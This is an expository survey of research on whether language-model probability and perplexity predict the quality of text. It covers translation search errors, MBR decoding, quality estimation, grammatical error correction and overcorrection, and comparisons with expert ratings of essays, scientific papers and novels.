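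In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) devised a search that is certain to find the mode. Adding a token can only lower a translation's log-probability, so once the search has found a complete translation that scores −12, it can discard every unfinished one that scores below −12. They ran the search on 2,169 English sentences with an English-to-German model. The BLEU scores in the table measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

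| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable token at each step | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was no text at all. As a hypothetical example, if a model gives each token of a good translation a probability of 0.6, a 20-token translation has a probability of about 0.000037. The empty translation contains only the end-of-sentence marker. If the model gives that marker a probability of 0.0001 at the start, the empty translation is nearly three times as probable as the good one. A good ten-token translation would have a probability of about 0.006, making it far more probable than the empty one. This is consistent with the finding that the most probable translation was empty for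 almost every source sentence longer than 40 tokens.

The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) distinguishes search errors, where the software misses the highest-scoring translation, from model errors, where the model gives a worse translation a higher score. Beam search worked well partly because its search errors kept it from finding the worse translations that the model scored higher.

Length normalisation helps more than Stahlberg and Byrne's conclusion suggests. Exact search reached a BLEU of 27.2 without normalisation and 36.4 with it, against 37.0 for ordinary beam search, so dividing by length recovered nearly all of the loss. Stahlberg and Byrne argue that this doesn't fix the underlying problem, because exact search still scored below beam search. All three scores are for the same sentences, which make up just under half of the test set, because the search took too long on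 the rest.

### Why the mode misleads

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, attribute flaws in machine translation to the search for the most probable translation rather than to the models. They drew 1,000 random translations of each source sentence from models that translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. These samples were closer to human translations in length and word choice than the output of beam search was.

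The translation models spread their probability over many different translations. On news text, the distinct translations among 1,000 English–German samples covered less than a tenth of the total probability on average. For 46.7% of the English sentences, all 1,000 German samples were different. Depending on the language pair, the empty translation appeared at least once for 2.8% to 33.3% of test sentences. For those sentences, it appeared only about 1.2 times per 1,000 samples. It can therefore be the most probable single output and still be rare, because thousands of reasonable translations share the remaining probability.

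Probability spread thinly over many outputs explains why the mode may be arbitrary, but not why it would be bad. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) makes a similar distinction. It agrees that the mode is a poor guide, but looks for what causes bad modes.

Eikema and Aziz propose choosing the candidate that agrees best with the rest of the distribution, an older method known as minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. With $S$ sampled translations $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ and a measure $u$ of how well a candidate $h$ matches each of them, the choice is

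$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h)$$

An empty candidate matches almost nothing in the sample, so it scores badly even if its probability is the highest. With 30 samples and a measure based on word matches, this scoring method did about as well as beam search on news and other test text, averaging 28.8 against 28.6 on the same measure. It did better than beam search when translating into Nepali and Sinhala, and worse between English and German.

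In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) replaced word matching with BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations. They drew 1,000 samples per sentence and had professional translators score the results with MQM, where lower scores are better.

| Translation | English–German log-probability | MQM | German–English log-probability | MQM |
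|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −38.0 | 0.39 | −23.0 | 0.45 |
| Beam search | −11.5 | 2.03 | −6.1 | 0.35 |
| MBR with BLEU | −11.2 | 1.86 | −7.1 | 0.32 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.1 | −18.7 | 1.57 | −11.8 | 0.30 |
| MBR with BLEURT, version 0.2 | −24.4 | 1.66 | −12.2 | 0.27 |

Professionals rated the translations chosen with BLEURT above the far more probable beam search output, although the difference was statistically significant only for translation into German. Major errors from inappropriate terminology in the German translations fell from 151 with beam search to 98 with the newer BLEURT. In the sentence about the outbreak, the model gave the literal translation, "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", a log-probability of −2.82 and a human translator's "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'" −18.1, which makes the literal version about four million times as probable.

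Less probable translations are not necessarily better, though. The human translation into English was much less probable than any machine's and received the worst score, because it contained critical errors. Choosing the sample that a quality-estimation model rated highest, without comparing the samples with one another, produced translations with log-probabilities of about −32 and −33. Professionals rated these 4.05 and 3.44 out of 6, below the 4.47 for beam search, and some were unrelated to the source sentence. MBR with BLEURT also needs a good translation model. With a smaller one, it lowered the professionals' rating from 4.31 to 3.55.

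### When model scores do predict quality

A year earlier, Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues (2020) had reached a more favourable result in *Unsupervised Quality Estimation for Neural Machine Translation*. They translated Wikipedia sentences in six language pairs and had at least three professional translators rate each translation from 0 to 100. The table shows how these ratings correlate with the length-normalised score, a corrected version of that score, and an estimator trained on 7,000 rated sentences per language pair.

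| Language pair | Average rating | Length-normalised score | Averaged with dropout | Trained estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 84.8 | 0.208 | 0.259 | 0.273 |
| English–Chinese | 67.0 | 0.257 | 0.321 | 0.371 |
| Romanian–English | 68.8 | 0.647 | 0.693 | 0.763 |
| Estonian–English | 64.4 | 0.486 | 0.642 | 0.635 |
| Sinhala–English | 51.4 | 0.399 | 0.460 | 0.473 |
| Nepali–English | 37.7 | 0.482 | 0.558 | 0.546 |

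Fomicheva and colleagues scored each translation 30 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, and averaged the results. This always raised the correlation. A score that varies with which parts are active is a sign of a poor translation. When they also translated with dropout, an Estonian sentence about fishing for Nile perch in Lake Tanganyika became "a silver thread and a penny" in one attempt and "a silver bullet and a candle" in another. A sentence that the model had translated well came out almost the same each time.

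The figures for German may be low only because most of the German translations were good, which left little variation to predict. The scores can fail badly on individual sentences, though. Two translations from Estonian had almost equal length-normalised scores, −0.50 and −0.48, but professionals rated the first 62 and the second 1.

These correlations are compatible with the mode, the model's most likely translation, being bad, because they come from a different task. Fomicheva and colleagues took one ordinary output for each source sentence and asked which outputs were good. Much of the correlation probably comes from differences between the source sentences, since a model tends to spread its probability and translate badly when a sentence is hard to translate. A search for the mode compares candidates for the same source sentence and keeps only the most likely one.

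Likelihood can correlate with quality even when the most likely translation is bad. Suppose that likelihood and quality are normally distributed across 999 candidate translations, with a correlation of 0.5. Now add an empty translation, with a likelihood four standard deviations above average and a quality four below. The correlation falls only to 0.48, but a search for the highest likelihood will nearly always return the empty translation. Eikema and Aziz cite earlier studies with this pattern, in which quality rises with likelihood up to a point and then falls.

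Fomicheva and colleagues' comparison of ways to generate translations supports the same conclusion. Random samples from their Estonian model were rated 42.0 on average, against 58.9 for beam search, yet likelihood predicted the ratings of the samples better (0.533 against 0.482). This may be partly because the samples varied more in quality. Longer training did not make the translations worse, but it weakened the relationship between likelihood and quality, because a model can keep reducing its training error by becoming more confident.

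### Token probabilities since 2025

More recent work has tried to repair the scores. Dinh and Niehues (2025), in *Are Generative Models Underconfident?*, start from the fact that a translator often has several good words to choose from. At one point in a translation from Vietnamese, a comma, "like" and "such as" were all reasonable continuations, so each had a modest probability. Their remedy is to find the group $C$ of leading tokens, which ends at the last steep drop in the ranked probabilities, and to give any token in it credit for the whole group:

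$$q_t = \begin{cases} \sum_{v \in C} p(v) & \text{if the chosen token is in } C \\ p(y_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the three continuations had probabilities of 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25 and the next candidate had 0.02, choosing "like" would score 0.90 instead of 0.30. The average of $q_t$ over the translation is its quality estimate. In eight translation tests, these estimates correlated with quality at 0.22 to 0.42, compared with 0.05 to 0.21 for the probability of the whole sequence.

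The improvement is hard to attribute because the new estimate, unlike the sequence probability, is an average, so some of the gain may come from removing the effect of length. These tests measured quality with XCOMET, a neural metric, rather than a panel of translators. The translation models were specialised systems with at most 1.6 billion parameters. Dinh and Niehues tested large language models on summaries, where neither score worked for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 (−0.006 and 0.004). That failure is difficult to interpret because the quality standard was another model's likelihood.

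Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, worked with large language models built for translation, Tower and ALMA, and changed the model instead of the formula. For each of about 2,000 English sentences, they collected 16 translations, scored them with a quality-estimation model called CometKiwi-XXL, and trained the translation model to make its likelihoods follow those scores. If $z_i$ is the log-likelihood of translation $i$ and $q_i$ its quality score, with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$, training minimises

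$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{z_i - \mu_z}{\sigma_z} \cdot \frac{q_i - \mu_q}{\sigma_q}$$

The training loss combines the negative of the correlation between likelihood and quality with a second term that keeps the model close to the best translations. After training, the average log-likelihood per token agreed with professional MQM scores about as well as some versions of CometKiwi did, and in some cases better. Translations also improved. On English–German, the 13-billion-parameter Tower model scored 94.2 on XCOMET, compared with 92.6 for GPT-4o.

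Wu and colleagues see this as support for the view that a good model should inherently "know" what makes a good translation. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because CometKiwi was trained on human ratings and the likelihoods were then trained to follow its scores. It does show that training can make likelihood reflect a professional norm.

Token probabilities could also help identify individual words that need correction. *Unsupervised Word-level Quality Estimation for Machine Translation* (2025) ranked words by surprisal, the negative logarithm of a token's probability, and compared the ranking with the edits of six translators. It scored the ranking by average precision, which is 1 if every word a translator changed ranks above every word left alone. Scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.30 in one set of translations and from 0.12 to 0.41 in another, depending on whose edits were used as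 the reference. Some of that range may reflect how much each translator edits, because a random ranking also scores higher when more words count as errors. Even so, a test with a single translator could have made the same signal look nearly useless or fairly good.

Researchers can also ask a large model to mark errors as a translator would. *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* found such annotations overly critical for Chinese–English, though prompts that used a scale of severity brought the resulting scores closer to human ones.

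### A critic made from likelihood

Correcting a text differs from translating it because most of the words should stay as they are. This suits likelihood, which works best when two sentences differ in a single element. The obstacle so far has been that someone must write the second sentence. Yasunaga, Leskovec and Liang (2021), in *LM-Critic*, have a program write it. Their critic makes small random changes to a sentence $x$ and calls the sentence correct only if no altered version is more probable. If $B(x)$ contains the sentence and its altered versions, the rule is

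$$x \text{ is correct} \iff x = \arg\max_{x' \in B(x)} P(x')$$

The changes include adding, deleting, replacing or swapping letters, and adding, deleting or replacing certain words. The table uses invented log-probabilities for some of the possible sentences.

| Sentence | Log-probability |
|---|---|
| \*Better that it | −24 |
| Alice likes cats | −28 |
| Alice liked cats | −29 |
| \*Alice like cats | −32 |
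| \*Alice likes cat | −33 |

Given "\*Alice like cats", the critic adds an "s", finds that "Alice likes cats" is more probable, and reports an error. Given "Alice likes cats", it finds only less probable neighbours and accepts the sentence. GPT-2 scores "\*Better that it" higher than either sentence, but this doesn't affect the critic's verdicts because "\*Better that it" is not a neighbour of either. Any minimum score that accepted "Alice likes cats" would also have accepted "\*Better that it".

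Yasunaga and colleagues tested the rule on about 600 sentences with human corrections. GPT-2 gave the corrected version the higher probability in 94.7% of pairs. The critic, which did not see the corrections, recognised only 65.1% of the faulty sentences and accepted 75.5% of the correct ones. Its task is harder because it detects a faulty sentence only if a more probable version happens to be among 100 randomly generated variants, and it accepts a correct sentence only if that sentence is more probable than all of them. With 400 variants, it recognised 74.0% of the faulty sentences but accepted only 68.7% of the correct ones. Larger versions of GPT-2 brought almost no improvement. Training examples selected by the critic nevertheless improved a separate correction program.

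Many of GPT-2's mistakes concern conventions. It gave "city centre" a higher probability than "city center", although the answer key treats the British spelling as an error. It also gave a sentence containing "was filmed on January 22 and is set to premiere" a higher probability than the key's version, which has a comma before "and". Many style guides would omit that comma because both verbs have the same subject.

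The rule can reverse the norm when a form is common but proscribed. Formal handbooks prescribe "Whom did you call?", but most people write "Who did you call?", and the two differ by one letter. If the model's probabilities follow usage, the critic will accept "who" and flag "whom" as an error. It would probably never compare the two Ukrainian phrases for raising a question, because changing «підняти» to «порушити» involves several letters. If it did compare them, it would have accepted the calque with most of the models that Babarytskyi and colleagues tested.

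### Minimal correction and rewriting

A learner writes "He go to school by foot every day". One teacher changes it to "He goes to school on foot every day", and another to "He walks to school every day". Both are good English, but the first is a minimal correction and the second a fluency correction. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) describes minimal correction as fixing grammar, spelling and punctuation while keeping the writer's phrasing, and fluency correction as allowing extensive rewording. Yasunaga and colleagues' critic is close to minimal correction because it is limited to small edits. A search for the most likely sentence among all those with the same meaning would tend to return the shorter and more ordinary "He walks to school every day".

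*Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* reports that large language models systematically overcorrect, changing text that was already correct, when the prompt is simply "Correct the grammatical errors". They swap synonyms, polish the style and rephrase clauses. The paper suggests that such prompts partly cause this, since they state a goal without specifying which edits are allowed. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) links overcorrection to pre-training, when a model learns to predict text. Instruction tuning may add to it, because people who rate a chatbot's answers usually like polished prose. A model judge that favours probable text could reward the same unnecessary changes.

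The usual score for minimal correction punishes them heavily. If $P$ is the share of a program's edits that are right and $R$ the share of errors that it fixes, then

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25\, P R}{0.25\, P + R}$$

Suppose a text has ten errors. A program that fixes eight and changes nothing else scores 0.95. One that fixes all ten but also makes ten stylistic changes scores 0.56, however good those changes are. The score penalizes a wrong suggestion more than a missed error, on the view that it does a learner more harm. An editor hired to make a report readable might prefer the second program.

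*Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* (2026) reduces over-correction without further training by keeping only the edits that appear in enough of the model's outputs. A higher threshold leaves only the edits that the model makes most confidently. Like MBR decoding, the method relies on agreement among outputs instead of a single output. However, voting can't remove a mistake that most of the outputs share, and some unnecessary corrections recur across outputs because they follow from what is common in the training data.

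Singular "they" is an example. Lund, Omelianchuk and Samokhin (2023), in *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation*, found correction programs changing "I asked Alex their phone number" to "his phone number", and "They are a linguist" to "They are linguists". To measure the effect, they replaced "he" and "she" with singular "they" in 195 sentences from a standard test and adjusted the verbs. The table gives each program's $F_{0.5}$ as a percentage.

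| Program | Original sentences | With singular "they" |
|---|---|---|
| GECToR | 58.3 | 48.7 |
| BART | 56.4 | 50.1 |
| EditScorer | 60.6 | 54.2 |

Swapping masculine and feminine words in a larger set of sentences changed the scores by less than one point, so the drop is specific to "they". Lund and colleagues suspect that it occurs because plural "they" is far more common in the training data. They trained GECToR further on about 2.2 million corrected sentences, with and without 50,000 extra examples of clearly singular "they". The extra examples reduced the gap from 5.9 points to 1.4. A linguist who read the output counted 8 sentences in which the program had replaced the pronoun or made the person plural, down from 32.

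These programs date from 2023 or earlier and are much smaller than current models, which may handle the pronoun better. Lund and colleagues chose to accept every use of singular "they" that some group of speakers accepts, though they acknowledge that some prescriptive grammars, including Strunk and White's *The Elements of Style*, advise against it. A publisher that followed Strunk and White would want some of the changes that this test counts as errors.

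## Comparisons with expert judgments of writing

An editor can use a style guide to settle whether to change a singular "they", but an examiner or journal reviewer has to judge a whole text, usually without a second version to compare it with. Perplexity changes with features of a text that no expert would reward or penalize, so it would be an imperfect substitute for expert ratings even if experts preferred predictable prose.

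### Length, repetition and full stops

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 to score 2,786 passages from articles that Wikipedia classes as good or featured. Most passages under 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, while those of longer passages tended to be much lower. If perplexity measured quality, the passages should all have had similar scores.

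In one example, a sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings that pleased the lower class has a perplexity of 77.3 on its own. A second sentence, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity", has a perplexity of 187.9 on its own. Joined together, they have a perplexity of 60.6, which is lower than either alone, because the model has already processed the first sentence when it reaches the second. If the first sentence's tokens keep their probabilities, the perplexity of the same second sentence must have fallen to about 40.

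Repetition has a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues added twelve more copies of each passage's last ten tokens, average perplexity fell from 412 to 4.84, and no passage's perplexity rose. When they repeated only the last token once, the average fell from 412 to 235, but that average is misleading because perplexity rose for 70% of the passages. A few passages with very high perplexities dominate the mean, so a median or an average of log-perplexities would be a safer summary.

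Removing the final punctuation mark raised average perplexity from 169 to 280, though a reader would hardly notice the difference. The starting value is different here because this test included very short passages. A full stop at the end of a sentence is usually easy to predict, so deleting it removes one of the most probable tokens. For example, if a sentence has four words with a probability of 0.01 each and a full stop with a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 46 with the full stop and 100 without it.

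### Too probable and too improbable

The most predictable text is not the best, even with length held constant. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages and compared 5,000 continuations from each decoding method with what people had written.

| Source of the text | Perplexity | Texts stuck in a loop |
|---|---|---|
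| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Most probable token at each step | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

Given an opening about unicorns in the Andes, a language model using beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over, because each repetition of a phrase makes the next one more probable. With random sampling, it produced incoherent text about "Bolivian Cavalleros". Holtzman and colleagues proposed nucleus sampling, which avoids both problems by drawing only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share, here 95%. For each method, they asked 20 people to rate how typical each of 200 texts was. They then trained a classifier to separate human from machine text using these ratings and the model's probabilities. On a scale where 1 means the classifier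 could not distinguish the two, nucleus sampling scored 0.97 and random sampling 0.67.

Holtzman and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice, suggest that human text is less probable than it could be because people avoid stating the obvious. That may be true, but human text could be less probable than beam search output even without this tendency, because the most probable output can be rare, as it was with empty translations. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with a log-probability of −51.1, but a typical sequence has about 60 heads and a log-probability of about −67.3.

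In *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) measured how ratings of generated text change across the whole range of likelihood. They had 146 crowdworkers rate 100 continuations by GPT-2, each 30 tokens long, on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". Average ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58, a perplexity of about 7, and then fell. For an opening about the Atlanta Falcons, a sensible continuation about the team's players had a log-probability of −74, while one that soon began repeating the opening had −14. For another opening, a continuation made up of garbled names had −229.

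Zhang and colleagues call the drop in quality among the most probable continuations the likelihood trap. Fewer than 0.5% of random samples were that probable, so the trap mainly affects programs that search for probable text. Over the rest of the range, quality rose with likelihood, but many of the improbable continuations were gibberish. The results therefore show that likelihood can separate gibberish from sense, but they provide little evidence about whether it can separate adequate prose from good prose.

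*On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* offers a theory of the curve's shape. There, Meister, Wiher and colleagues (2022) measure the information in a text $y$ by its negative log-probability under a model $q$, and call the average over the model's own output its entropy:

$$I(y) = -\log q(y), \qquad H(q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[I(y)\right]$$

The entropy of the 100 coin tosses is 67.3. The hypothesis is that people find a text human-like when $I(y)$ is close to $H(q)$. Text with much less information is dull, and text with much more is hard to process.

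To test this, the researchers used several methods to generate stories with GPT-2 and news summaries with another model, BART. Five people recruited online rated each of the 200 texts per method and task. Texts whose information content was within one standard deviation of the entropy were rated significantly higher than the others. The worst-rated stories tended to contain far too little information.

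This supports the theory for text that is too probable, but the methods used to generate the text may account for some of the difference. Beam search produces text that is both highly probable and dull, so a comparison that pools all the methods will associate high probability with dullness. A typical amount of information also does not guarantee quality. Random samples from a model have a typical amount of information almost by definition, but those of Holtzman and colleagues were often incoherent.

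### Newer models and professional fiction

All three experiments used models that are now very old, and their raters were members of the public. *A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) turns to models that developers have tuned towards human preferences with a reward model, a network that predicts which texts people will prefer. In the usual idealised account of such tuning, a base model $p$ and a reward $r$ give a tuned model

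$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\, p(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ controls how far tuning may depart from the base model and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives

$$\log p(y) = \log q(y) - \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + \log Z$$

Most texts sampled from the tuned model should have a similar $\log q(y)$, just as most series of coin tosses have a similar log-probability. Among those texts, a higher reward must go with a lower probability under the base model. This negative relation comes from how the texts were sampled, so it would not necessarily appear in a collection of human writing.

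*LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (Sui, 2026) tested 28 open-weight models on professional fiction, including stories that *The New Yorker* published from 2010 to 2019. Each model read a story up to a certain point and wrote the next sentence. The story's actual next sentence had two to four times the surprisal (negative log-probability) per token of the model's sentence. Instruction tuning usually raised this ratio, for example from 2.21 to 3.90 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on *New Yorker* stories.

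Even random samples from the base models were more predictable than the authors' writing, whereas GPT-2's random samples had been less predictable than human text. The choice of human text may explain part of the difference, since Holtzman and colleagues took theirs from the same web collection that GPT-2 was trained on, and literary fiction is probably harder for a model to predict.

Sui also asked whether less predictable passages were better written, scoring quality with a reward model trained on experts' preferences instead of collecting new expert ratings. For the human sentences, the average correlation between surprisal and quality was 0.07, so surprisal accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in quality. The correlation for *New Yorker* stories was 0.02. In 34% of the combinations of model and story collection, quality rose and then fell as surprisal increased, but the peak was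 about two standard deviations above the mean, where there are few passages. Sui concludes that the link with quality is strong, but these figures do not support that. They suggest that more predictable prose is not better among professional stories.

### Graded essays

Examiners' grades for language learners show the opposite pattern. Kharkwal and Muresan (2014), in *Surprisal as a Predictor of Essay Quality*, scored 3,975 English essays by non-native speakers, which assessment specialists had graded low, medium or high. Their language model was a parser trained on the *Wall Street Journal*, which predicts the grammatical class $c$ of each word as well as the word $w$ itself. Surprisal therefore splits into a syntactic part and a lexical part:

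$$-\log P(w \mid \text{context}) = -\log P(c \mid \text{context}) - \log P(w \mid c, \text{context})$$

| Grade | Total surprisal | Syntactic | Lexical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6.22 | 2.46 | 3.76 |
| Medium | 6.10 | 2.35 | 3.75 |
| High | 6.09 | 2.27 | 3.82 |
| Correlation with grade | −0.15 | −0.39 | +0.08 |

Better essays had more predictable sentence structure but slightly less predictable words. For example, a learner who writes "the people is" makes the structure less predictable and loses marks, while a precise but uncommon noun raises lexical surprisal and gains marks. The two effects partly cancel in total surprisal, which is all that ordinary perplexity measures. The paper's text describes the correlations of essay quality with structural, lexical and total surprisal as negative, but its table gives the lexical one as positive.

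Essays by learners of Swedish provide more direct evidence that errors drive the relation. Muñoz Sánchez, Dobnik and Volodina (2024), in *Harnessing GPT to Study Second Language Learner Essays*, scored essays with GPT-SW3, a model trained on Nordic languages. Average log-perplexity fell steadily with the writer's level on the standard European scale, from 5.25 for beginners (A1) to 3.67 for advanced learners (C1). If scores at each level are normally distributed, a random A1 essay has a higher perplexity than a random C1 essay about 97% of the time. But a random B1 essay has a higher perplexity than one from the neighbouring level B2 only about 61% of the time, so the score would be a poor way to place students in courses.

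The researchers also had a second collection of 502 essays, each with a corrected version.

| Course level | Original log-perplexity | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 4.13 | 3.05 |
| Intermediate | 4.28 | 3.11 |
| Advanced | 3.59 | 3.10 |

Correcting the errors lowered the perplexity of every essay and almost eliminated the differences between levels, so perplexity was responding mainly to errors. An examiner could presumably still tell the beginners' corrected essays from the advanced students' by range of vocabulary or quality of argument. The advanced students' more ambitious vocabulary may even have raised the perplexity of their essays and hidden other improvements.

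Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues then looked at individual tokens in 30 essays. Errors explained about 65% to 80% of the tokens with very high surprisal at the two lowest levels, but fewer than half from B2 upwards. The other high-surprisal tokens included names, quotation marks and rare words. Swedish can also form one kind of future with either "kommer att" or "kommer" before a verb. The version without "att" is rarer in writing, and the verb that followed it had high surprisal, although the researchers treat this as variation, not a mistake.

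High surprisal can also fall on a correct word next to an error. When a learner left out the first word of "i alla fall" ("anyway"), surprisal spiked at "alla". A teacher who used such scores to highlight problems would also have to look at the surrounding words.

*Learning to Write Rationally* (2024) also found that learners' essays become less surprising and closer to native writing as their proficiency in a second language increases. The agreement with experts is particularly close when they rate a narrow skill. The Learning Agency's *The Hidden Link Between Language Learners and Language Models* describes a measure of how predictable word combinations are according to BERT, which correlated at 0.67 with experts' ratings of how accurately learners combined words in writing and at 0.80 in speech. Experts judge this skill by ordinary usage, which a learner departs from by writing "do a decision"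 instead of "make a decision".

Length is a serious confounder for overall grades. In *Assessing text readability and quality with language models*, Liu (2020) trained models on articles from *The Guardian* because professional journalists had written them. Scores based on language models, including GPT-2, correlated with human ratings at 0.4 to 0.6 on seven of nine datasets. The datasets included ASAP, a collection of graded school essays. *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) reports that one rater's scores for ASAP essays correlated at 0.74 with the number of tokens, and suggests that better students wrote more in the time available.

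If perplexity had a correlation of −0.6 with length in these essays, a figure invented for this example, and no other connection with quality, its correlation with the scores would be about −0.6 × 0.74 = −0.44. That would be enough to reach the lower part of the range that Liu reports. Comparing essays of equal length, or adding length to the regression, would show how much of the correlation remains.

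Kharkwal and Muresan anticipated that their result might not apply to better writers. High surprisal often comes from grammatical errors in weak essays, but in strong ones it may come from varied sentence structure, which readers tend to prefer, so the correlation could change sign. Studies of scientific papers and novels fit this prediction, although neither tests it properly.

### Reviewers' ratings of scientific papers

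Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, scored the abstracts of more than two million papers, all published after the models' training data ended so that no model could have memorised them. For 8,005 conference papers on OpenReview, a website that publishes peer reviews, average ratings rose slightly with perplexity. The correlation was at least 0.03 for every model. A correlation of 0.03 means that perplexity accounts for about 0.1% of the variation in ratings.

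They also compared 127 award-winning conference papers with 10,639 others. The award winners had higher perplexity, a statistically significant difference. The published test statistics imply an AUC of at least 0.56, so perplexity would be of very little help in picking award winners.

Perplexity was more closely associated with disagreement. Reviewers of papers in the top fifth by perplexity used words such as "perhaps" and "might" more often than reviewers of papers in the bottom fifth. In the natural and social sciences, high-perplexity papers were more common in both the most and the least prestigious journals. With Llama 3, ordinary research articles had an average perplexity of 9.15, compared with 12.25 for papers connected with *Nature*'s list of ten people who shaped science in 2024 and 12.09 for retracted articles. A high-perplexity abstract may therefore describe either a breakthrough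 or a study that was later retracted.

In the arts and humanities, the relation was reversed and considerably stronger. Perplexity had a correlation of −0.23 or lower with a journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite its articles. Zhang and Evans conclude that the sciences reward surprise but the humanities do not. Differences in topic and abstract format could contribute to this result. For example, an abstract full of historical names is hard to predict however original its argument is.

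None of this measures the quality of prose directly. The reviewers read the whole paper and judged its methods and results as well as its writing, while the models scored only the abstract. Zhang and Evans replaced words with synonyms to check that perplexity reflects ideas more than phrasing, and found that it moved by less than half a standard deviation. Even a somewhat smaller shift is large compared with a correlation of 0.03. At that correlation, papers one standard deviation apart in rating differ in log-perplexity by only 0.03 standard deviations on average. The OpenReview papers also appeared after May 2023, when authors could already use chatbots to polish their abstracts. If they did so more often for weaker papers, that alone could produce a correlation of this size.

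### Canonical novels and bestsellers

*Good Books are Complex Matters* (Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-2 models to measure the perplexity of 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. It counted a novel as canonical if it was in the Penguin Classics series or its author appeared in the *Norton Anthology* or often on university reading lists. Canonical novels and those by Nobel laureates had the highest perplexity. Bestsellers and novels with high ratings on Goodreads, a website where ordinary readers review books, were below the collection's average.

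Experts and the public thus seem to judge predictable prose differently, at least as measured by these categories. The researchers also trained a classifier to distinguish each group from other novels by features such as vocabulary, sentence length and emotional tone. Leaving out perplexity lowered its F1 score, which penalises both missed books and wrongly included ones, from 0.77 to 0.74 for the canon and from 0.76 to 0.68 for novels by Nobel laureates. The second drop is hard to interpret because there were only 85 laureates' novels and the score varied considerably between runs.

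Those 85 novels came from just 18 authors, so a few writers with an unusual style could account for much of the group's high average. The canon has a similar problem, since a famous author's minor books could count as canonical too. GPT-2 was also trained on recent web pages, so the language of 1890 should be harder for it to predict than that of 1990, regardless of a book's quality. Bizzoni and colleagues report that the share of novels in their quality categories was fairly stable over the decades, which reduces this concern, but the canon and the bestsellers could still differ in age. Famous novels are also more likely to appear online, and if GPT-2 had memorised passages from them, their perplexity would be lower and the real gap would be larger than the measured one.

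The selection of books also limits the conclusion. The collection favours novels that many libraries hold, so it leaves out manuscripts that publishers rejected, many of which would presumably be hard to predict because they are badly written. Nearly all the books in it had been edited, so probably few contained many errors. Differences in perplexity between them therefore reflect style, subject and period much more than correctness. For example, a canonical novel may have a high perplexity because it breaks a punctuation rule that a bestseller follows.

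A better test of professional standards would compare drafts with their edited versions, as the Swedish study did with learners' essays. This would keep the subject and author the same and allow the results to be broken down by type of change. Legal and medical publishers could supply the texts. In a contract, an editor may replace a synonym for a defined term with the term itself, and this repetition should lower perplexity. In a leaflet for patients, replacing a stock medical phrase with a plain explanation could raise perplexity, even though it improves the text for readers.

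## Using likelihood to filter, judge and reward text

Human editors can't read a trillion words of web text or check every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers replace most expert judgments with automatic scores. Some of these scores are likelihoods. Others, such as ratings from a model judge (a language model that rates texts in place of a person), may unintentionally depend on likelihood.

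### Filters for training data

Much of the web consists of menus, advertisements, spam and repeated legal notices. To remove them, a developer can train a small language model on a trusted reference collection, such as Wikipedia, calculate each web page's perplexity under that model, and keep the pages with the lowest perplexities. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) describes this method and notes that "high-quality" has no clear definition for training data. In practice, the choice of reference collection determines which pages count as high-quality.

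Since very low perplexity can come from repetition, some developers discard text at both extremes. *SynthCoder* (2025), which describes a code-completion model, drops the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. The reasoning is that the model has already learned the first group and the second contains more errors.

The main alternative is a classifier that learns to tell reference text from ordinary web pages. If its training data contain equal numbers of both, an ideal classifier gives a document $d$ the log-odds

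$$\log \frac{P(\text{reference} \mid d)}{P(\text{web} \mid d)} = \log P_{\text{reference}}(d) - \log P_{\text{web}}(d)$$

It compares two likelihoods, whereas a perplexity filter uses only the first. Subtracting one from the other reduces the influence of words that are rare everywhere, much as SLOR does. But a document will still score higher if the reference collection covers its subject more than the web does.

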